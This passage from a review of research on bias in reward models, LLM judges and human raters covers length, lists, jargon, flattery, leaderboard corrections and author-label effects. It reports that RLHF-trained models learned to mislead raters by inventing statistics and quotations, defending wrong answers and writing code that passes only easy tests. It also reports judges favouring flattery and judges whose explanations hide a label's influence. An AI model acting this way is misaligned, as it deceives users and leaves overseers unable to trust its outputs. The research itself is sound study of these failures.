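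There is less evidence about how such preferences affect the chatbots that developers train on them. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. They call this comparison preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

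In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect directly on people. They used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from a public chatbot site. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

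| Task and reward | Change in the share of outputs people approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, public votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised approval but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. Raters used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. Besides adopting a confident tone, the trained model invented statistics and quotations, defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead,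 the resulting models misled people far less.

However, the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

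Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the reward model based on public votes. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer version of Llama and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the task with the other reward model or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

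Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic because human raters often can't read everything either. This is true of some rating tasks, but the missing information narrows the finding. The human results still show that people in a hurry approve more wrong answers from a model whose training rewarded arguments nobody had checked against the story, though not that RLHF usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would also be better at spotting the corrected model's mistakes.

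## Length, lists, jargon and flattery

Reward models can come to favor long answers or bulleted lists, just as they can come to favor confident ones. In ordinary text, longer answers often contain more information, so a model that has to predict which of two answers a rater chose can do fairly well by picking the longer one. Such a model will also favor padded answers.

### From raters' choices to a score

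Developers build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score. They then train it on raters' choices with the formula given earlier, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

For each pair, training reduces −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c is the score of the chosen answer and r_r is the score of the rejected one. This quantity is large when the rejected answer scores higher, so each training step raises r_c relative to r_r.

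The formula does not include the raters' reasons. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs in which exactly one answer uses a list, and the list answer wins 655 times. Suppose a very simple reward model can detect only whether an answer has a list, and adds w points if it does. The 655 wins push w up and the 345 losses push it down, and they balance when σ(w) = 0.655, which gives w = ln(655/345), or about 0.64 points. The result is the same whether the raters liked lists or cared only about accuracy and the more accurate answers happened to use lists.

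A real reward model can detect much more than lists and could in principle learn to recognize accuracy. But it may still rely on lists because they are easier to detect than factual errors. This can bias the reward model even if the raters were unbiased.

A developer who always picks the higher-scoring answer exaggerates the preference for lists, as in the earlier example of the gentle and blunt replies. When two answers are otherwise equal, the developer picks the one with a list 100% of the time instead of 65.5%.

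### Five features in rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people's preferences with those of reward models and LLM judges on five features common in AI-written text: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. Flattery here means agreeing with users and praising their questions, which researchers call sycophancy. A vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

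For each feature, the researchers made 100 pairs of answers that were meant to differ only in that feature. To test length, for example, they had GPT-4o lengthen an answer and then shorten the lengthened version. They compared these two rewrites and left out the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. The flattery questions all expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology.

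Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features. The vagueness pairs required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those, although they knew what the study was designed to detect.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a rater chooses the version with more of a feature, such as length. Miscalibration is the share in which a model and the human majority choose differently. If a model chooses the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, people choose it in 34, and both choose it in 25, the model's skew is 60% and the human skew is 34%. The model alone chooses the longer answer in 35 pairs and people alone do in 9, so miscalibration is 44%. Miscalibration can be high even when the skews match, because the model and people can choose the longer answer equally often but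 in different pairs.

The study tested four reward models trained on the same public collection of pairs. Overall, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but the pattern differed greatly between features.

| Version with more | People chose it | Reward models chose it | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% | Inherit |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Opposite directions |
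| Vagueness | Well under half the time | About 61% | Opposite directions |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Human dislike almost absent |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly less often than people | Little shift in either |

Only the preference for structure fits the definition of inheriting, because people and reward models shifted in the same direction by about the same amount. Reward models leaned toward length and vagueness, which people tended to dislike. The models had hardly any preference about jargon, and differed from people there because people disliked it.

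The three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, behaved differently from the reward models on flattery. They chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time, so the judges add a bias of their own. The reward models' training data can't explain this bias, because the LLM judges are separate products trained on other data.

No feature in the table shifts a model's choices more than people's on the same pairs. Amplification appears only when the models are compared with their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, structured answers won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer was structured, and the reward models then chose structured answers 89.5% of the time. Some of this increase probably comes from always choosing the answer with the higher score. Majority voting raises the human figure in a similar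 way. If each person chooses the list 75% of the time, a majority of three chooses it 84% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues summarize the results as correlations between having a feature and being chosen. The average over the five features is −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The average for people combines a strong preference for structure with a strong dislike of jargon. For length, the correlations are −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the model. These don't fit the choice rates well, because people chose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, which should give a correlation of about −0.33, but the direction is the same by both measures.

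### How far to trust the human votes

The human majority vote is an unreliable standard for some features. The reported agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on about 57% of the vagueness pairs but only 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the comparison is slightly unfair because raters could also declare a tie. Still, the winner of a given length pair seems to have been decided largely by chance, so even an ideal judge would often disagree with the vote. The overall human preference for shorter answers is more reliable, since it rests on 89 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points around 33.7%.

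The rewrites also changed more than one feature at a time. In the printed example of a lengthened answer, about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds a recommended duration and an effect on stress hormones, so a rater might have preferred it for those facts. In the printed vagueness example, the vague answer is a bulleted list and the specific one is prose, so the models' apparent preference for vagueness could partly be a preference for lists. People also preferred lists, but they chose the specific answer in that example.

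The flattery result has a different weakness. The crowdworkers read replies to someone else's opinion, so the praise wasn't aimed at them. People who had asked the question themselves might have enjoyed being told they were right, and the 50% figure doesn't rule this out.

The study told crowdworkers to choose the response they preferred and gave them no criterion, so their preference for structure isn't a bias by the definition used so far.

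### Who labelled the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the training labels as human choices and conclude that standard training magnifies small patterns in them. But people supplied few of these labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe how they assembled the collection from existing datasets:

| Who or what decided which answer was better | Pairs | Share |
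|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10.4% |
| People who rated the answers' helpfulness | 7,221 | 8.8% |
| A rule about refusing harmful requests | 6,709 | 8.2% |

The dataset behind the last row counts as human-labelled in the paper, but Liu and colleagues created the pairs themselves by always preferring a refusal when the request was harmful and an answer when it was harmless. The four reward models used a later version of the collection with about 5,000 fewer pairs. The removed pairs came from the part that ArmoRM had labelled, so the shares hardly changed.

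People therefore compared the quality of the answers in only about 9% of the pairs. The 65.5% win rate for structured answers mostly reflects the choices of ArmoRM and GPT-4. A human preference for structure could still have affected that rate indirectly, if people's ratings had shaped those two models, but the study doesn't trace this.

Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model higher than answers from much larger ones. They suspected a bias, so they subtracted 0.1 points from the small model's scores before selecting pairs. They did not try to find the best size for the correction, and any bias that nobody noticed would have stayed in the labels.

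Researchers in this field often rely on AI labels. Liu and colleagues mention another widely used collection of about 700,000 pairs, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels. A reward model trained on such data learns to imitate other automated judges, whether or not those judges agree with people.

### Whether the directions fit

If reward models learned a preference from their labels, the labels should show the same preference. Labels in the training sample favored structure and, slightly, jargon. People rejected jargon in the rewritten pairs, and the models' preference fell between the two. The shortcut explanation predicts this. Jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary pairs, so a model can learn to value it, while people who see the same answer with and without jargon prefer the plain version.

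Length is an exception. The reward models favored longer answers, even though length had about the same weak, negative correlation with winning in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs. The models therefore can't have learned this preference from an overall tendency for longer answers to win.

The overall correlation might hide opposite tendencies in different parts of the data. Refusals are usually short, and they are the preferred answer whenever the request is harmful. The pairs that GPT-4 labelled come from a dataset designed to counteract biases such as the preference for length. Together these two groups make up nearly a fifth of the collection, and they could cancel out a preference for long answers in the rest. A model might then learn to favor short answers to harmful requests and long answers to everything else. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report a separate correlation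 for each part of the data, which would be needed to check this.

The preference might also come from the language model that developers start with. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 10 leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score many words as one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. In earlier work, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

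Across the 10 models, those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, while those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the original Gemma and Llama models, before any training on preferences. The difference also persisted when they trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data, including the Skywork pairs.

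Christian and colleagues tested words about values, not length or lists, but their result shows that a reward model can have a preference it didn't learn from its labels. A bias in a reward model is therefore not enough to show that the raters were biased. Training two different base models on the same labels would help identify the source, because a bias that appears in only one of them can't come from the labels alone.

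### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the unwanted preferences. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and left the winning answer unchanged. For example, GPT-4o filled a losing answer in plain language with jargon, and the answer kept its losing label. They made 500 to 1,000 such counterexamples for each feature and trained the reward models further on them.

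| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 points |
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 points |
| Structure | −10.0 points | +4.7 points |
| Flattery | −7.9 points | +3.8 points |

The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often people and models chose a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same.

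With only 100 pairs per feature, the margins of error are 10 to 15 points, so the fall in disagreement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The models chose long answers less often after retraining, but they disagreed with people about individual pairs almost as much as before. This is unsurprising if the human votes on those pairs were mostly noise.

This method can overcorrect, as it did for structure. The reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and the counterexamples taught them to choose such answers less often than people. The method treats every feature as a fault, so a developer first needs to know how people respond to that feature. If the original preference was justified, even a correction that works as intended can increase a judge's error.

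Retraining on three features together also worked fairly well. The models' rate of choosing the longer answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, closer to the human rate of 33.7%. Their rate of choosing the answer with more jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

These experiments show that a few hundred labeled pairs are enough to change a reward model's preferences. They don't show that the original labels created those preferences, because counterexamples could also weaken a preference that came from the base model.

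### Differences between LLM judges

If LLM judges had all learned the same human preference for length, they should all favor longer answers. Soumik tested five judges using the signed score described earlier, where +1 means always choosing the text with the cue and −1 means never choosing it. The length test used 50 pairs, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words on average) meant to add no new facts. The formatting test compared markdown with plain prose.

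| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three judges favored the longer answer and two leaned slightly the other way. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to about 0.27, so neither negative score differs clearly from zero. The 0.56 gap between Llama and Claude is too large to be chance. One of the paper's summary claims, that all the judges disliked the longer versions, contradicts its own tables.

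To test whether the judges simply reward length, Soumik also cut complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of the 25 pairs. Claude therefore favored useful extra length but not padding, while Llama favored both. A preference for length also depends on the prompt. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from −0.04 to +0.26.

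Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except Llama. It also mattered far more than the order of the answers, for which no judge's score exceeded 0.04. But the order test used two identical texts, which a judge can easily call a tie, so it doesn't show how much order matters when answers differ but are close in quality.

The judges' preference for markdown varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose it in every math pair (+1.00), but for creative writing their preference scores were +0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Each figure comes from just 10 questions, but the pattern makes sense, since headings and lists help more in a worked solution than in a story. Soumik acknowledges that judges may be responding to a real advantage of markdown in technical answers.

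It is unclear whether the judges amplify a human preference for markdown or inherit it. In the small comparison described at the start, Soumik's two annotators chose markdown in 57% of cases, well below four of the five judges, which would mean the judges amplify the preference. The crowdworkers in Bharadwaj's study chose structured answers about 90% of the time, roughly as often as those four judges, which would mean the judges inherit it. Bharadwaj's figure comes from more people and more pairs, but majority voting inflates it, and the two studies used different texts. Soumik's annotators also agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. The gap between judges and people is therefore less certain than the judges' preference for markdown, which is strong in both studies.

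### Adjusting leaderboards for length and style

Public leaderboards based on human votes face the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each model a single strength, β, instead of scoring each answer. If voters prefer longer answers, a model that usually writes them gets a higher β.

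LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, describes a statistical correction. It adds the difference in style to the formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-word difference therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 words (20/1020), but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 words (20/60). The regression estimates all the models' strengths and the effect of style, γ, together. It can separate them because the same models are compared many times with answers of different relative lengths. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, γ captures that advantage, so it isn't counted in the model's strength.

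When LMSYS included length and three kinds of markdown in its regression, the coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the variables are measured in standard deviations, as is usual in such regressions, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one wins about 56% of the time. The same increase in lists raises the chance of winning to only about 51%.

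Leaving length out of the regression more than tripled the coefficient for lists, to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so this coefficient included some of the effect of length. A reward model can likewise attribute one feature's effect to another when the two usually occur together.

The correction changed the ranking considerably, though the top model stayed first. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

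A lower rank after the correction doesn't prove that style had misled the voters. LMSYS points out that some features, such as an explanation of the reasoning behind a solution, make an answer both longer and better. The regression can't distinguish these from padding, so it also removes some of the credit for thoroughness. Voters on Chatbot Arena tended to choose longer answers, but in the rewritten pairs, Bharadwaj's crowdworkers usually chose the shorter one when the added text was mostly padding. The two groups differ in other ways, but one plausible reason for the contrast is that the voters were often rewarding content.

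*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the regression to emojis and to tone, which a Gemini model classified. Length remained by far the strongest factor, with a coefficient of 0.238. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the number of emojis made almost no difference. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, perhaps because some users ask to be insulted for fun. A cheerful tone isn't the same as flattery, but these voters were judging answers to their own questions, unlike the crowdworkers in the flattery test. Their votes are a reason to doubt that people are as indifferent to flattery as that test suggests. But the friendlier answers may also have been better, as may the longer ones.

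The same technique can correct for things outside the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for an answer's loading time as well as its length and markdown. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site now called Arena added two corrections in May 2026 for votes it collects in the middle of ordinary chats. One removes an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other removes an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

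Automatic benchmarks use similar corrections for LLM judges. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used a regression to estimate what the results would be without the influence of length. The corrected results correlated better with Chatbot Arena's ranking than the original ones did.

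This improvement also suggests that the judge favored length more than people did. The voters on Chatbot Arena favored longer answers too, so if the judge had given length the same weight as they did, removing its effect from the judge's ratings alone should have made the match worse. In the simplest case, the correction improves the match only if the judge's weight on length was more than twice the voters'. The judge would then have amplified the voters' preference for length, although that preference may have been partly for more complete answers.

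## Being told that a human or an AI wrote the text

Researchers can change the stated author of a text without changing the text. This avoids the main weakness of the experiments on tone and length, in which rewriting an answer often changed its content too. Several groups have used this method to test people and models on the same texts. Both tend to favor a text more when it is attributed to a human than when it is attributed to an AI, but results differ on whether the attribution affects people or models more.

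### Queneau's style exercises

In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau told one trivial story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, chose 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which of the two versions fitted each style better.

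Some people saw no information about the authors. Others saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The rest saw the labels swapped. The models judged the pairs under all three conditions.

| Raters | Chose GPT-4's version, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | +13.7 points |
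| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | +34.3 points |

People chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time under true labels and 61.5% of the time under swapped labels, a shift of 13.7 points. Models went from 29.8% to 64.1%, a shift of 34.3 points, or 2.5 times as much. The models therefore amplify the human bias. Each of the 13 models shifted more than the human average, so a few extreme models don't explain the result.

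Swapping the labels has about twice the effect of adding labels to an unlabelled pair, because it moves the human label from one text to the other. Compared with no labels, the true labels lowered the rate at which people chose GPT-4's version by 7.5 points, and the swapped labels raised it by 6.2.

The original labels also differed in prestige, because one named Queneau, a celebrated writer. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and then with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The models' shift was about as large both times, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. People did not take these extra tests, so part of their 13.7-point shift may reflect respect for Queneau. If so, their bias toward human authors in general is smaller, and the models amplify it by more than 2.5 times.

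The result also doesn't depend on GPT-4's writing. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by all 14 of them, and swapping the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

The models had to explain their choices, and their explanations changed with the labels. When the labels were correct, models chose GPT-4's Cockney version in 9 of 39 runs, and one praised the phonetic spelling in the translation of Queneau. When the labels were swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 runs, and another model called the same translation "nearly incomprehensible". People's choices on this exercise changed by only 11.6 points.

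Such explanations can hide the label's influence, because they refer to real features of the text. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between paired texts that carried notes about their authors and dates. The notes shifted the choices, but none of the models' explanations mentioned them.

### Logical fallacies in news comments

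In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should keep fearing snakes because that fear has long saved lives. Each person saw either one author label on every comment or no labels. People had in fact written all the comments with help from AI.

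| Label | People's rating of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

A human label raised the rating of a fallacious comment by 0.95 points compared with no label, while an AI label raised it by 0.13. Sound comments averaged 3.84, with little difference between labels. The participants were therefore giving fallacious comments too much credit when they thought a person had written them, rather than penalizing AI. Asking people to choose between two texts can't separate these two biases, because every choice for the human-labelled text is also a choice against the other.

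Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No two labels produced significantly different ratings, even when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or to act as experts. A test across all five labels did find a small effect, but the models were still clearly less biased than the human raters, at least on fallacious comments.

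The models ignored the label, but they were no better at judging logic than people who saw no label. Those people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with gaps of 1.24 points for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. Hiding the author from human raters therefore separated good arguments from bad ones at least as well as replacing the raters with any of these models.

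### Eye movements and attention weights

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, found that people and LLM judges both rated health answers higher when the answers were labelled as human-written. The study used answers to 150 health questions, some by professionals and some by GPT-4o, and showed them with the label "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated". Forty people without medical training each read 12 answers and rated how much they trusted them on a five-point scale. Trust averaged 3.80 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label. Eight LLM judges also gave higher ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

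The real author affected people's ratings more than the label did. People gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 3.85 and the professionals' answers 3.62, so they trusted AI-written answers more, even though labelling an answer as AI-written lowered their trust in it. The models also rated the GPT-4o answers higher whatever the label, which may be related to AI judges' tendency to rate their own writing higher.

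Whether the label effect is a bias depends on the criterion being rated. Who wrote an argument doesn't change whether it contains a fallacy, so the author should not affect a rating of logic. Someone who can't check a health answer may have good reason to trust a doctor more than a chatbot. But readers can't tell from the label "Human Authored" whether the author is a doctor, so it gives them little reason for extra trust.

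Sun and colleagues also tracked people's eye movements. People looked at the label more often when it said human and at the answer more often when it said AI, which suggests that a human label made them check the content less. Response times in the other experiments fit this explanation. Nahar's participants finished about three minutes sooner when the label was "human" or "human with AI assistance" than in the other groups. In the Queneau experiment, people took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 seconds with them.

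Sun and colleagues looked for something similar in models by measuring attention weights, the numbers that control how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation inside the model. In the six models they examined, the label received more weight per token on average than the answer, and the difference was larger when the label attributed the answer to a human.

A control test weakens the apparent similarity to the human pattern. When the researchers replaced the author label with the meaningless placeholder "[TAG]", the placeholder received more attention than either real label. High attention to a label therefore doesn't show that a model treats the named author as trustworthy.

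Sun and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty by calculating the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability a model assigns to each score from 1 to 5. Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one score and highest when all five are equally likely. It was higher with the AI label than with the human label or the placeholder, which gave similar results. The models therefore became less certain because of what the AI label meant, not just because a label was present.

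### Small effects on readers of stories and advice

Readers don't always rate a text much lower when they think an AI wrote it. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had people read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers saw a label crediting the story to an American fiction writer, some saw one crediting it to Claude, and the rest saw no label. On a 1-to-7 scale, the 254 readers included in the analysis gave the stories average ratings of 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant.

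The margin of error on the 0.20-point gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.44 points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate bias. The average also hides differences between readers, since those with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story when it was labeled as human-written, while those with a high opinion showed no such preference.

The label had a much larger effect on readers' beliefs about the writing process. When the story was labeled as human-written, they estimated that it had taken 148 minutes to write. When it was labeled as AI-written, they estimated 6 minutes. Readers who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, even among those who thought Claude had written it. Imagining more effort may have increased their enjoyment, or they may have assumed that a story they enjoyed had taken longer.

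In Festor, Snels and Kleinberg's *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. GPT-4 had written half of the advice. In the first experiment, labelling advice as AI-written lowered its average quality rating by 0.12 points on a five-point scale when a human had written it, and by 0.22 points when GPT-4 had. The effect did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The researchers excluded almost a third of participants because they couldn't remember what they had been told about the author.

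In their second experiment, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. The average quality rating was now clearly higher with the human label (3.91) than with the AI label (3.60). They conclude that the evidence for a bias against AI is limited, although this experiment, with its more noticeable labels, did find one. As with the health answers, people preferred what the AI actually wrote, rating advice written by GPT-4 at 4.05 on average and advice written by humans at 3.46.

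These human results differ less in effect size than in statistical significance. The gap between the labels was about 0.14 standard deviations for the stories, 0.2 for the health answers and 0.26 for the advice in the second experiment. In the Queneau experiment, it was 0.28 on a similar measure for percentages. Most of the evidence therefore fits a small human preference for text labelled as human-written, which small studies can easily miss. The 0.82-point gap between human and AI labels on fallacious comments is the exception.

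### Why the results conflict

The table compares the experiments on models. Agrawal and Mamidi also tested author labels in their study of decision models, but not on people.

| Study | Task | Labels shown | People's shift | Models' shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | Choose the better match to a style | Two | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | Choose the better answer or story | Two | Not tested | 4 to 22 points |
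| Agrawal and Mamidi | Choose the better text | Two | Not tested | −0.2 to 32.1 points |
| Agrawal and Mamidi | Score one text | One | Not tested | At most 1.6% of the scale |
| Nahar and colleagues | Score a fallacious comment | One | 0.82 on a scale of 1 to 5 | No significant differences between labels |
| Sun and colleagues | Score trust in a health answer | One | 0.13 on a scale of 1 to 5 | Same direction |

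Newer models may be less biased on average, but age alone can't explain the conflicting results, because they also appear within the same model. Haverals and Martin tested models available by mid-2025, including some that were already old, while Nahar and colleagues used several newer ones. In Marioriyad's experiment, swapping human and AI labels on stories moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices by 22 points, but the same model hardly responded to labels on the news comments. The health and fallacy studies both tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The decision models, which date from 2026, also responded strongly to labels in some tasks.

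A label might affect a judge's choice more when there is no right answer. Marioriyad and colleagues tested this by using the same format for stories and for explanations of factual questions. Swapping the human and AI labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 points on stories and 4 on explanations, and Gemini's by 22 and 6. Each figure comes from only 100 pairs, so a 4-point shift could be chance, but both models shifted more on stories, as predicted.

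The decision models fit it less well. When Agrawal and Mamidi swapped the labels on pairs of jokes, Clef Flash's probability of choosing a text was 3.6 points higher with the human label. The difference was 32.1 points on summaries, which a judge can check against the original post. The label also affected Jev more on summaries than on jokes (13.7 points against 7.0), but it affected Perplexity Decider slightly less on summaries.

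One of Queneau's exercises forbids the letter "e". The human translation obeys this rule, but GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of runs with true labels and 64% with swapped labels. The labels therefore swayed them despite the clear rule, perhaps because language models of that period were bad at counting letters. People chose GPT-4's version less often when the labels were swapped (18%, down from 39%), but with just over 30 people in each group, this could be chance.

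The explanation also fails for people in the fallacy experiment. They showed their largest bias when judging logic, which they could in principle check without outside knowledge. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people relied on the label because fallacies are hard to spot. Health answers are also hard for untrained readers to check, but the label changed ratings of those answers much less.

Task format is the explanation that best fits the models' results. Labels cause large shifts only when a judge has to choose between two labelled texts, and the shifts are much smaller when judges score texts. The contrast is clearest in Agrawal and Mamidi's study, where the same models did both tasks. Swapping author labels changed Clef Flash's choice on 39.5% of summary pairs, but labels never moved any model's scores by more than 1.6% of the scale.

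Labels that shift scores only slightly can still change many choices between texts. Suppose a judge scores two texts from 1 to 5, and without labels the gap between their scores follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If labeling one text as human and the other as AI gives the first a 0.1-point advantage, swapping the labels reverses the judge's choice whenever the original gap is smaller than 0.1 points in either direction. That happens in about 26% of pairs, even though 0.1 points is only 2.5% of the scale's range.

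Showing two labels side by side might also matter because it makes the contrast between human and AI obvious, which may lead a model to treat the contrast as relevant to the task. None of these experiments can separate this effect from the effect of choosing, because every choice task showed two labels and every scoring task showed one. Agrawal and Mamidi also used different texts for choices and scores. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the same judge score two labelled texts shown together, and choose between two texts when only one is labelled.

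The health and fallacy studies may not conflict in their findings about models. Sun and colleagues compared ratings of the same answers under just two labels, which makes a small shift easier to detect. Nahar and colleagues compared five labels and corrected for the number of comparisons, so a shift of the same size could have missed the significance threshold. Their overall test did find a small effect.

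The format doesn't explain why models responded more than people to the labels on Queneau's exercises but less than people to the labels on fallacious comments, because people and models had the same format within each study. Most of the conflict between the studies comes from the unusually large human effect in the fallacy study. If another group repeated that study and found a human shift closer to the 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations seen elsewhere, much of the conflict would disappear.

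### Whether models learned the preference from people

Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned a human prejudice against artificial creativity during training, from both text and human ratings. Sun and colleagues more cautiously raise the possibility that models read many complaints about AI writing and came to associate the words "AI-generated" with criticism.

Human ratings are a less obvious source of this bias, because a rater who compares two unlabelled chatbot answers can't express a preference for human authors. Ratings could still contribute indirectly if training on them leads models to give the answers users seem to expect, since a model may treat an author label as a hint about the expected answer. That would be deference to the user rather than prejudice against AI writing.

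People and models are biased in the same direction, which is weak evidence that models learned the bias from people. If they did, both should respond most strongly to labels on the same texts. In the Queneau experiment, the models' three largest shifts were on the Cockney, abusive and rhyming slang versions, while people's were on "Tactile", "The rainbow" and "West Indian". The lists don't overlap, although each human figure has a margin of error of about 25 points. A correlation across all 30 versions would be a better test.

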